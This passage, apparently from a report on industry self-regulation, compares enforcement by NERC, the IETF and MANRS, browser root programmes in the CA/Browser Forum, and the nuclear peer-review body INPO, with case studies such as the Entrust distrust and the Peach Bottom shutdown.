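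NERC withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. Duke's revenue in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, so the $10 million fine equaled less than four hours of revenue. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, though the law allowed more than $1 million per violation per day. Most violations bring no fine. If a violation poses little risk and the company fixes it, the regional entity normally records it and closes the case.

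NERC defends this leniency by saying it wants companies to find problems early and report them. If every missed deadline or incomplete record led to a fine, staff would have a reason to keep quiet. NERC made a similar argument when companies complained in the early years that they were spending a lot of time documenting compliance with rules that did little for reliability. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to identify such rules, and the following year FERC approved retiring 34 requirements.

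Small fines can still be enough to get a regulated monopoly to take precautions, because it can usually charge its customers for the precautions but generally not for the fines. The case for larger fines is stronger for a company that sells electricity in a competitive market, because it pays for both out of its own profits.

The other companies also have little reason to protect an offender, because fines generally reduce the charges that fund NERC and the regional entities, which slightly lowers their own costs. A fine leaves the utility connected and its customers supplied, so it is a more believable threat than cutting a bank off from SWIFT.

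Publicity does less to enforce security standards than it could. Since 2020 NERC and FERC have kept security cases confidential, including the details of the violations, because the information might help an attacker. This protects the grid, but customers, investors and other utilities cannot tell which companies have poor security or judge whether a penalty was adequate.

### Twelve years from a freeze to a rule

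Mandatory standards help only if they cover the right dangers, and power plants were known to fail in cold weather long before a NERC standard addressed the problem directly. In early February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down plants across Texas and the Southwest, and more than four million customers lost power over several days. Staff from FERC and NERC then recommended that owners protect exposed pipes and instruments from freezing. Texas regulators had recommended much the same after a freeze in 1989, but many owners had not followed that advice.

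By then NERC had been able to enforce mandatory standards for almost four years, but it responded to the staff report with a voluntary guideline on preparing plants for winter. For a plant selling power in the competitive Texas market, freeze protection meant spending money now to prevent a loss that might not come for years. The plant might even profit from high prices in a cold spell if its rivals froze and it did not.

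Another cold spell caused an emergency in the South in January 2018, and NERC began work on a mandatory rule the following year. It had not finished when a much worse storm hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). Freezing equipment was the largest cause of power plant failures. Natural gas supplies also failed, and section 215 gives NERC no authority over gas wells or pipelines, so a freeze-protection standard could have prevented only part of the disaster.

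NERC filed its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them two months later, but companies did not have to comply until April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 outages. In December 2022, before the standards became binding, Winter Storm Elliott forced several utilities in the eastern United States to impose rolling blackouts.

Owners continued to argue over who should pay. NERC wrote a stricter standard with specific requirements for freeze protection, which FERC approved in February 2023. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Rehearing of Cold Weather Standard* (2023) reports that industry groups asked FERC to reconsider, arguing that the standard did not take enough account of cost, and that FERC declined. The standard still let owners decline certain improvements under an exemption that used the terms "unreasonable cost" and "good business practices."

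The 2025 version removed those terms, but an owner can still seek an exemption if the cost of a retrofit would make an existing plant close early or a developer abandon a new one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that enforcement staff could not judge such claims objectively. A council of grid operators raised the same problem, saying that the owner and the regional entity might both lack the information to prove that a plant would close. FERC approved the exemption anyway, and the regional entity must check each claim.

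The deadlines are also long. Under a corrective plan, an owner has up to 48 months to install new freeze protection or 24 months to repair existing protection, and it can request more time if it cannot finish. Allowing 48 months may be reasonable for a large plant that has to schedule the work around maintenance shutdowns, but it could leave a known weakness in place for four winters.

Winter reliability seems to have improved. During severe cold in January 2025, grid operators did not have to cut off customers to keep the system running, and a review by FERC and NERC staff credited better preparation. It is hard to say how much NERC contributed, because Texas had introduced its own winter requirements after 2021, operators had changed their forecasts, and the cold was less extreme in some of the places that had suffered most.

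North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003 since the rules became mandatory. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because such blackouts were also rare under voluntary rules, with nearly 38 years between those of 1965 and 2003. The cold-weather case is stronger evidence that legal authority does not guarantee timely rules. In 2011, NERC had the authority to propose a rule and FERC had the authority to order one, but neither did so until the failures had happened again.

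NERC usually responds to complaints about delay by saying that technical rules need input from the people who will apply them. It has also tried to speed up the process. RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot* reports that industry voters rejected a set of changes to NERC's drafting procedures, then approved a revised set by 183 votes to 7.

### Data centres that drop off the grid

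NERC has another chance to write a rule before a disaster, this time for large data centres. Their equipment is sensitive, so they may switch to backup power when grid voltage dips, even for a fraction of a second. If many switch at once, generators are suddenly producing far more electricity than customers are using, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage and can damage equipment or shut down power plants.

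In July 2024 data centres in northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 megawatts in this way. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) begins its timeline of NERC's work on the problem with that incident, although there had been earlier ones. NERC (2026) told its board that it had analysed many unexpected losses of such loads since 2022, and that the industry's planning studies had not predicted them.

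NERC started with advice, as it had after the 2011 freeze. In September 2025 it sent recommendations to utilities and grid operators and asked what they were already doing. Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This stronger alert, issued on 4 May 2026, set out seven "essential actions" and required companies to report their progress by 3 August. NERC also published a guideline for the data-centre industry and others, which its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes as non-binding.

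The alert had a serious gap. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that it was addressed to companies already registered with NERC. These included the utilities that supplied the data centres but generally not the data centres themselves. A utility could ask a customer to change its equipment, but NERC could not fine the customer for refusing.

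Section 215 already covers users of the bulk-power system, so NERC could close the gap without a new law. It needed to change its registration criteria and write standards for the new category. In April 2026 it proposed to register sites that used at least 20 megawatts and connected to the grid at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. Walton's (2026) *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* reports that by October, after companies had commented, the proposed thresholds had risen to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller operators some expense but leave out sites that might cause trouble if many of them disconnected at once.

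NERC told FERC in March that it planned to file the first standards by the end of the year. On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file them by 31 December, because the problem called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The American Public Power Association reports that NERC described the order as consistent with its existing plan. The order therefore does not explain why NERC chose that date, but it made it much harder for NERC to miss that deadline.

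Six days after the order, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected again, and the grid lost 3.8 gigawatts of demand, about two and a half times as much as in 2024. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator.

NERC moved faster than it usually does. It shortened the planned comment period on the draft rules from 45 days to 30. The rules passed their final industry ballot by mid-October, so the board did not need its power to override a no vote (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about eight months after its standards committee authorised the first step and 28 months after the 2024 incident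 in Virginia.

One reason for the speed may be that many of the companies voting would not bear most of the cost. Utilities and power plant owners had a strong interest in rules that made data centres behave more predictably. But in the ballots on freezing, plant owners were voting on their own expenses. Industry voting may therefore delay rules for established companies more than rules for newcomers, which have had less time to organise and hold fewer of the votes.

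The first standards also do not yet cover the hardest part, which is how data centres must perform during a disturbance. They cover how data centres connect, what information they give grid operators, and how they coordinate their protective equipment and record disturbances. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the regional entity for Texas, describes a NERC working group as still drafting the request that would begin the process for a performance rule. FERC has given NERC until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further standards. PJM, which is not waiting for that plan, sent FERC its own proposal in November after considering requirements for data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

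## Internet standards: who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, is the internet's main standards body. It publishes technical specifications that computers use to exchange data, such as those for sending email and loading web pages. Many of the engineers who write them work for companies that compete to sell routers, software and network services. Unlike NERC, which gained the power to punish from Congress, the IETF has never had such a power, yet companies all over the world follow its most important standards.

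The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members, so it cannot expel anyone. Anyone can take part by signing up, according to an introduction from the Internet Governance Forum. The IETF calls its standards voluntary and writes that it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet". *There Are No Standards Police*, an essay by Nottingham (2024), takes its title from the regulars' stock reply to newcomers who expect the IETF to punish companies that break a rule.

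Companies conform mainly because a product that ignores a popular standard won't work with other products. If a company sells a web server that doesn't follow HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, its customers' websites won't load, and the company finds out at once and loses the sale. Hundreds of other standards never caught on. Nottingham considers this healthy because, when adoption is voluntary, a standard can fail without doing much harm and companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

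### Filtering that protects other people's networks

That mechanism fails when a company can ignore a standard without breaking its product. One example is BCP 38, the IETF's 2000 recommendation against forged sender addresses.

Every packet of data carries a sender's address, which routers normally don't check. An attacker can therefore send small requests to thousands of servers and give a victim's address as the sender. The servers send their replies, which may be many times larger, to the victim, whose connection fails under the load. The victim sees only traffic from the servers and has no easy way to find the attacker.

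Under BCP 38, each network should inspect the packets leaving it and drop any whose sender address does not belong there. This takes some staff time and can block legitimate customers by mistake. The network gains almost nothing, because the filter stops attacks that start inside it but none that arrive from elsewhere. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) write in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that filtering benefits "other people's networks (and their customers)". In the condition for compliance, c is small, but p, s and b are all close to zero.

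Volunteers have measured adoption since 2005 by running a program that tries to send forged packets from their own connections. In 2013 the project's researchers estimated that about 25 percent of networks let such packets out (Internet Society 2013). Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the tested networks did so in the year to August 2019. CAIDA, the San Diego research centre that now runs the project, reports in *State of IP Spoofing* that 202 of 777 networks, or 26 percent, did so in November 2026 in direct tests on the older and more common kind of internet address. The volunteers are not a random sample, so the true share is uncertain, but the tests show no sign of improvement in 13 years.

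Between 2016 and 2018, Luckie and colleagues also sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, with no measurable effect. In April 2018 they began posting monthly lists of these networks where other network engineers would read them, and repairs doubled from 10.6 a month to 21.5. In the United States, the share of failing networks that fixed the problem within a year rose from 16 to 24 percent. Public embarrassment evidently had some effect, but not nearly enough. For every block of addresses the researchers saw repaired, nearly 13 showed no sign of repair.

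Some companies may even profit from the problem, because many cloud companies sell protection against the attacks that filtering would help prevent. Luckie and colleagues relate an anecdote about a filtering requirement that almost made it into the US government's security rules for cloud suppliers. The suppliers had it removed, saying it was too hard to implement.

### MANRS: a pledge with a public score

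Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) tries to give networks a reason to behave well by putting their reputations at stake. Network operators started it in 2014 with the Internet Society, a non-profit, and the Global Cyber Alliance, another non-profit, now runs it. By February 2024 it had about 1,100 participants (Daigle, 2024).

MANRS mainly addresses false routing information. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, and by default they accept these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced a route to YouTube's addresses. Other networks passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. MANRS requires network operators to register the routes they announce in a public database and to filter out false announcements from their customers.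 It also requires cloud and content-delivery companies to filter out traffic with forged sender addresses, but only recommends this for network operators.

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022), the first independent study of these routing rules, found fairly good compliance. In May 2022, 95 percent of the operators' networks met the registration rule, and 83 percent of all participating networks fully met the filtering rule. None of the 24 large networks fully met the filtering rule, though half of them passed on bad announcements from their customers no more than about 2.5 percent of the time. Among small networks, about 60 percent of participants had secured every route they announced with a cryptographic record, compared with 25 percent of non-participants. MANRS may have caused some of this difference, but careful operators are also more likely to join.

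MANRS participants did no better than other networks at blocking packets with forged addresses. Luckie and colleagues separated tests that participants had probably run on their own networks, as MANRS asks applicants to do, from tests that visitors had probably run. In the first group, 11 percent of networks let forged packets out. In the second, 25 percent did, compared with 22 percent of networks in general. A company testing itself can choose a well-kept part of its network, rather than whatever connection a visitor happens to use.

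Incentives may explain why participants did better at registering their routes than at filtering forged packets. Registering makes an operator's own addresses harder to hijack, so the operator benefits even if nobody checks its compliance. Filtering forged packets gives it no such protection.

MANRS staff can audit participants and suspend or expel those that fall below the minimum, under a charter that took effect in July 2025 (Robachevsky, 2025, *Announcement and publication of a new MANRS standard*). Participants can appeal to a steering committee, most of whose members they elect (MANRS, 2025). In 2022, before this charter took effect, Du and colleagues found 35 operators' networks that had broken the registration rule in every weekly check for three months and were still listed as participants. They concluded that MANRS had not taken on rigorous enforcement. Companies could also choose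 which of their networks to enrol, and eight announced addresses only from networks they had left out.

MANRS has relied more on publicity. In July 2023 it began publishing operators' scores, which it had previously sent to them privately. If a volunteer's test shows forged packets leaving one part of a network, the network's score for that month is about 49 percent, according to MANRS's *FAQ*. If nobody runs a public test, the score is blank, so an operator that never tests its own network can avoid a bad mark unless a visitor runs the test.

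In January 2026 MANRS asked its community what should happen to participants that break the rules. One option was to suspend them if they had not fixed the problem after a grace period. The other was to let them leave or stay on the list with a poor public score. Respondents slightly preferred the second, according to the Internet Society's *Community Survey Results*. Even suspension would be a mild penalty, because the operator would lose a badge but could still carry traffic as before.

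### Certificates and the companies that issue them

Web security has a much stronger penalty. When people visit their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties its name to an encryption key. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome to Block Entrust Certificates in November 2024* (2024) compares certificates to passports. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the website's name and signs the certificate. The browser accepts the signature only if the issuer is on the trusted list built into the browser or operating system.

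In general, any issuer on that list can vouch for any website. If thieves trick or hack one careless issuer, they can impersonate a bank that buys its certificates from a careful one. The bank cannot protect itself by choosing a better supplier, so everyone on the web depends on the worst issuer that browsers accept.

Issuers and browser makers write the common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which they founded in 2005. Their main document, the Baseline Requirements, specifies how an issuer must verify that a customer controls a website and how long a certificate may last. It also requires issuers to revoke a certificate, meaning cancel it before it expires, within 24 hours for the most dangerous faults and within five days for most others. Issuers must have regular outside audits too.

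Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a member that wants to change the rules needs two other members to endorse the proposal. After at least a week of discussion, members have seven days to vote on a public mailing list. Two-thirds of the issuers' votes must be in favour. On the browser side, yes votes must number at least half the votes cast, plus one.

Few companies vote on the browser side, so each has a lot of influence. In a 2020 vote on the bylaws, 21 issuers took part but only four browser-side companies did (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot Forum-12*, 2020). Four browser-side companies also took part in a 2022 vote, including Apple, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox (Coclin, 2022). With the 2020 turnout, two browser-side companies could block a proposal by voting no, while issuers would need eight no votes.

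Under its bylaws, the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". The companies that maintain the lists of trusted issuers, chiefly Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, punish issuers that break the rules. Each runs a root programme with its own admission rules and decides alone whether to keep an issuer. An issuer that is removed cannot sell certificates for public websites, because its certificates would make a browser display a warning.

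Browser makers are also unusually good at catching violations. Since 2018 Chrome has required issuers to record new certificates in public logs, which anyone can search. Researchers and rival issuers check the logs for certificates that break the rules. An issuer that finds a fault is also supposed to report it publicly, explain the cause and say how it will prevent another. A badly made certificate is therefore much harder to hide than an unsafe valve in a chemical plant.

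Issuers still have a reason to break the rules, especially on revocation. A customer that has to replace hundreds of certificates in five days may suffer outages and blame the issuer. An issuer that quietly gives its customers more time is easier to do business with than a strict competitor.

### How Entrust lost its place

Entrust, a long-established American issuer used by many banks and government agencies, gave its customers too much time to replace faulty certificates. In March 2024 it reported on Mozilla's public bug tracker that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The missing link did not by itself put anyone at risk, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust at first argued against revoking them. *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates*, a page by the rival issuer Sectigo, describes the revocations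 that followed as extremely delayed.

Anyone can comment on such a report, and browser makers' staff and outside researchers asked why Entrust had kept issuing faulty certificates after it learned of the problem, and why it had made similar mistakes after promising in earlier years to improve. New reports of other faults followed. On 7 May Mozilla published a list of the recent failures and gave Entrust until 7 June to explain them and present a plan. Entrust met the deadline, but many readers found the plan vague, and the company submitted a longer version later that month.

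On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises, and concluded that continued trust in Entrust was no longer justified. Google later moved the date to 11 November to match a new version of the browser. Apple chose 15 November and Mozilla chose 30 November, according to DigiCert, another Entrust rival.

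The cut-off applied only to new certificates. Chrome reads the timestamp from the public logs and accepts an older certificate until it expires, so a website that used Entrust had months to change supplier. This makes removal a more believable threat than disconnecting a bank from SWIFT, because a browser maker can put an issuer out of business with little disruption to the websites that depend on it.

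Entrust first kept its customers by reselling certificates from another issuer, SSL.com. In January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Entrust's competitors stood to gain from its punishment, which is unusual in an industry body. Sectigo and DigiCert had both published pages for Entrust customers who needed a new supplier.

### Earlier and later removals

DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, had a far more serious failure. Hackers broke into its systems in the summer of 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public or the browser makers. A Gmail user in Iran noticed a warning in Chrome in late August, and within days the major browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar.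 The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for public services, took over the company's operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Size did not protect Symantec, one of the world's largest certificate issuers. In March 2017, Google proposed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Google's staff said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates on its behalf, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and misleading and said that Google had singled it out. After months of public negotiation, Google adopted a schedule that ended in October 2018. Meanwhile, Symantec sold the business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake of roughly 30 percent in DigiCert. Symantec stopped being an issuer but recovered much of the value of the business, a far milder outcome than bankruptcy.

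In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would not accept certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It again cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises. Chunghwa is Taiwan's largest telephone company and Netlock also sells electronic signatures, so both had other sources of income.

Browser makers use this penalty often enough for issuers to take it seriously. Of the 21 issuers that voted in the Forum's 2020 ballot, at least four (Camerfirma, TrustCor, Entrust and Chunghwa) have since lost the trust of one or more major browsers, none of them through a Forum vote.

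### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

The Forum's members vote on the rules, but browser makers have shown that they can overrule the result. The clearest example is the limit on how long a certificate may last. A thief who steals a website's key can misuse it until the certificate expires, because browsers do not reliably detect when the issuer has revoked a certificate. A certificate may also remain valid after the website's name has passed to a new owner. Shorter lifetimes reduce both risks, but website operators have to renew more often, and one missed renewal can take a site offline.

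In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of website security certificates from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but only about a third of the certificate issuers were, and the ballot failed. Many issuers said their customers did not want the extra work.

In February 2020 Apple acted alone and announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September with a lifetime of more than 398 days. A website can't easily use one certificate for iPhones and another for everyone else, so issuers had to stop selling longer-lived ones. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and that summer the Forum wrote it into the Baseline Requirements, less than a year after the issuers had defeated it.

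One strict browser maker is enough to bind the whole industry, provided that it has too many users for websites to ignore. The others do not have to agree, and they may prefer to let someone else take the first complaints. A small browser could not do this. If it rejected certificates that its competitors accepted, its users would see warnings on ordinary websites and switch to another browser. (Cloud and chip suppliers might have similar power over AI developers.)

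By the next vote, the issuers had reason to expect that certificate lifetimes would be shortened however they voted. Google had said in 2023 that it intended to limit certificates to 90 days. In April 2025 the Forum voted on a proposal by Clint Wilson of Apple to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 issuers. Five issuers abstained and none voted against. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

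Some issuers, including Japan's JPRS, still had doubts. The Greek academic issuer HARICA had argued that 100 days would be secure enough without the strain of monthly renewals, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Wilson chose 47 days because automated systems commonly renew a certificate after two-thirds of its life. A 47-day certificate would be renewed after about a month, leaving roughly two weeks to fix any problems.

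The lopsided result had causes besides fear of another decision by Apple. Software for automatic renewal had become much more common since 2019, and some issuers had begun to sell it. Sectigo endorsed the proposal, and its *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* advertises a system for managing renewals. Issuers also gained time by negotiating, since Apple's first draft would have cut the limit to 45 days in 2027, two years earlier than the version that passed.

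### Judges with an interest in the market

Browser makers in the Forum have power over issuers but not the reverse, since no issuer can remove a browser. The Baseline Requirements place their duties on issuers, and browser makers can add further demands without a vote. Issuers help write the rules, but a few much larger companies decide what happens to an issuer that breaks them, so it would be misleading to describe the system as issuers policing themselves.

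Issuers nonetheless have good reason to stay in the Forum. Without it, each browser maker would write its own rules, and an issuer would have to satisfy all of them. The Forum gives issuers a common set of rules and a chance to point out costs that browser makers may not see. Browser makers benefit too, because they can more easily defend a penalty when the offender helped write the rule.

Some issuers complain that browser makers judge their own competitors. Google announced its own issuer, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, two months before it proposed to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. Google Trust Services now offers free certificates to the public, and Chrome handles well over half of the world's web browsing. Removing an issuer from Chrome could therefore leave Google with one fewer competitor. Browser makers also benefit from strict rules, while issuers and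 their customers pay most of the cost.

The browser makers reply that they act for their users, who cannot judge an issuer themselves and would be harmed by a false certificate. Google says it keeps an issuer only if the issuer's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk. The incident reports on Entrust and Symantec are also public, so anyone can read them and decide whether Google treated the two companies fairly. Google Trust Services has to report its own mistakes in the same place.

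Mozilla's decisions are probably the best evidence that Google was not simply removing competitors. Mozilla sells no certificates, and it reached much the same conclusion on both companies. It is not entirely independent of Google, which pays to be Firefox's main search engine and provides most of Mozilla's revenue that way. But Mozilla published its own list of Entrust's failures seven weeks before Google announced a decision.

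An issuer has no independent body to appeal to, even if the browser makers have judged fairly so far. MANRS offers an appeal against losing a badge, but Entrust could only ask each browser maker to reconsider a decision that ended its business as an issuer. Entrust could have sued, but a lawsuit takes years and customers leave within months.

In 2024 the European Union limited browser makers' discretion by adopting a law that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that national authorities have approved. European issuers had wanted this protection, but Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that it could force browser makers to trust an issuer they considered unsafe. The final text lets a browser maker take precautions when it has well-founded concerns about a security breach, but requires the maker to notify the European Commission and the issuer's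 national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the issuer keep its approval, the supervisor must ask the browser maker to lift the precautions.

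## Nuclear power and chemicals: two voluntary programmes after disasters

Certificate issuers obey browser makers because a browser maker can put them out of business. Nobody had that power over American chemical companies when accidents turned the public against them, and the companies that ran nuclear plants answered only to a federal regulator. Each industry set up a programme to police itself, but neither programme could impose fines, and a company could in principle refuse to join. The nuclear programme still gained real power over its members, while the chemical programme had very little for at least its first decade.

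### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped and part of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned from that incident. Operators at both plants misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but Davis-Besse was running at low power and its core survived.

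Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to share such lessons and to check how well each plant was run. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. All 22 companies with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belong to INPO, and none has left. INPO's board consists of their chief executives and its own.

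INPO writes standards that often go beyond federal rules, and it visits each plant about every two years. The fullest reviews take a team of roughly 18 to 25 people, many of them from other utilities. Utilities expected to lend INPO about 650 staff for short assignments in 2025. The reviewers watch maintenance work and see how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. A maintenance manager from another plant knows where maintenance departments tend to cut corners, and also learns how another plant runs its department.

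At the end of a visit, INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the utility's chief executive what the team found. Members must keep the reports confidential and may not use them to gain an advantage over one another, but the ratings are shared within the industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's account of INPO's early years based on well over a hundred interviews, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every plant's rating, company by company, from best to worst. An accident at a low-rated plant might also have hurt the plants run by the other executives in the room.

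A bad rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. Its members have told INPO to give NEIL their inspection reports, and INPO writes that the results affect their premiums, though it gives no figures. NEIL would struggle to inspect the plants as well by itself. Because the utilities share the cost of large claims, they have a financial reason to want NEIL to be strict with one another. A reactor owner can't avoid the premiums by going without insurance, because federal rules require cover for damage at the site.

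If a member does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member. It has apparently never had to do so, since every operator has remained a member.

The NRC's power makes these steps more serious. When INPO finds a problem that a utility must report to the NRC, it first gives the utility a chance to report it, then makes sure the NRC knows. Otherwise, INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants mostly private. King and Lenox counted only two times by 2000 that INPO had chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

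### Peach Bottom

INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for more than two years without getting the changes it wanted. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter, which the president of Philadelphia Electric forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told Austin and the company's chief executive, James Everett. A year later they rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low". In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods, he met Everett and Austin privately. An inspection that October found some improvement, and INPO raised the rating to 4.

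On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric's investigators later heard that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Operators had also played video games on the computers and had rubber-band fights.

INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but it was six engineers from General Electric who reported the sleeping operators. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the control room more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. They worked alongside the crews every night, so they could see things that a visiting team would probably miss because operators behave differently when an inspector is present.

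Even the shutdown did not at first persuade the company's leaders that they were part of the problem. INPO inspected the plant again in September 1987 and returned its rating to 5. At a meeting the next month, Everett asked the inspectors why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, Austin resisted letting INPO read the company's investigation files and agreed only after a long telephone call.

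Pate then bypassed them and addressed the January letter to the head of a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. He called the conduct at Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the NRC, any of which could raise the company's costs.

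Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Within months both Austin and Everett had left, and Joseph Paquette became chief executive that spring. Rees treats the episode as evidence of how much INPO could do once it was willing to confront a member.

That seems right about the final push, but the company was already losing money on a closed plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, also told Congress in May 1988 that the company needed substantial changes in personnel at every level before the plant could restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the commissioners did not allow a restart until April 1989, and the shutdown cost the company about $250 million. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed. The fine alone would have put little pressure on the company compared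 with two years without the plant.

The case fits the condition for compliance fairly well. From 1984 to 1987, INPO was good at detecting poor management, so p was high, but its sanction s was only some embarrassment and perhaps a larger insurance bill, which the company's leaders could tolerate. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant and would decide when it reopened.

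### Davis-Besse and the objection to secrecy

Davis-Besse, the plant whose valve had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident, later came close to a serious accident itself. In March 2002, workers repairing its reactor found a hole about the size of a football in the lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel liner about three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding back the water, at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

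The leak had lasted for years, and rust-coloured deposits had been visible on the lid during a shutdown in 2000. INPO teams visited regularly in that time but did not get the owner, FirstEnergy, to deal with it, partly because much of the industry believed boric acid would dry out on such a hot surface and do little harm. Inspectors from other utilities bring expertise, but they may also share the mistaken beliefs of the people they inspect.

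The government did no better. In late 2001 the NRC drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision. A powerful regulator is therefore not enough if it shares the industry's reluctance to shut down a plant. In 2003 INPO started special visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

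Critics have long objected that INPO's secrecy hides danger from the people most exposed to it. People living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in their lowest category. In 1984 a campaign group linked to Public Citizen, the consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded, asked the NRC to release incident reports that INPO had given it in confidence. A federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them in 1992.

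INPO replies that its inspections work because they are confidential. Plant staff speak frankly because they trust the inspectors to keep what they hear private and use it to improve the plant. If outsiders misused the reports, INPO argues, members would tell it less and its own teams would write more cautiously. The public can also learn about plants from the NRC, which inspects every one and publishes its findings. In June 1986 the NRC criticised Peach Bottom's management in terms much like INPO's.

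The argument about candour is a good one for most reports, but it is weaker when a company has heard the criticism and rejected it, as Philadelphia Electric did. By then the inspectors already have the information and need a way to make the company act on it. Publishing a plant's rating only after it fails a second inspection would keep most members' reports private. But that rule would have exposed Philadelphia Electric only in the autumn of 1987, six months after the shutdown, unless INPO had inspected more often or refused to raise the rating in 1986.

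It is difficult to say how much safer INPO has made the industry overall. Rees considers its self-regulation a surprising success, and INPO reports that worker accident rates and radiation doses are near record lows. But over the same decades, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and owners learned that a well-run plant sells more electricity. Every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

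### Responsible Care's early years

The chemical industry does allow such a comparison. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and the members ratified it the following year because they were worried about their reputation after Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people regard as unsafe or do not trust to regulate themselves.

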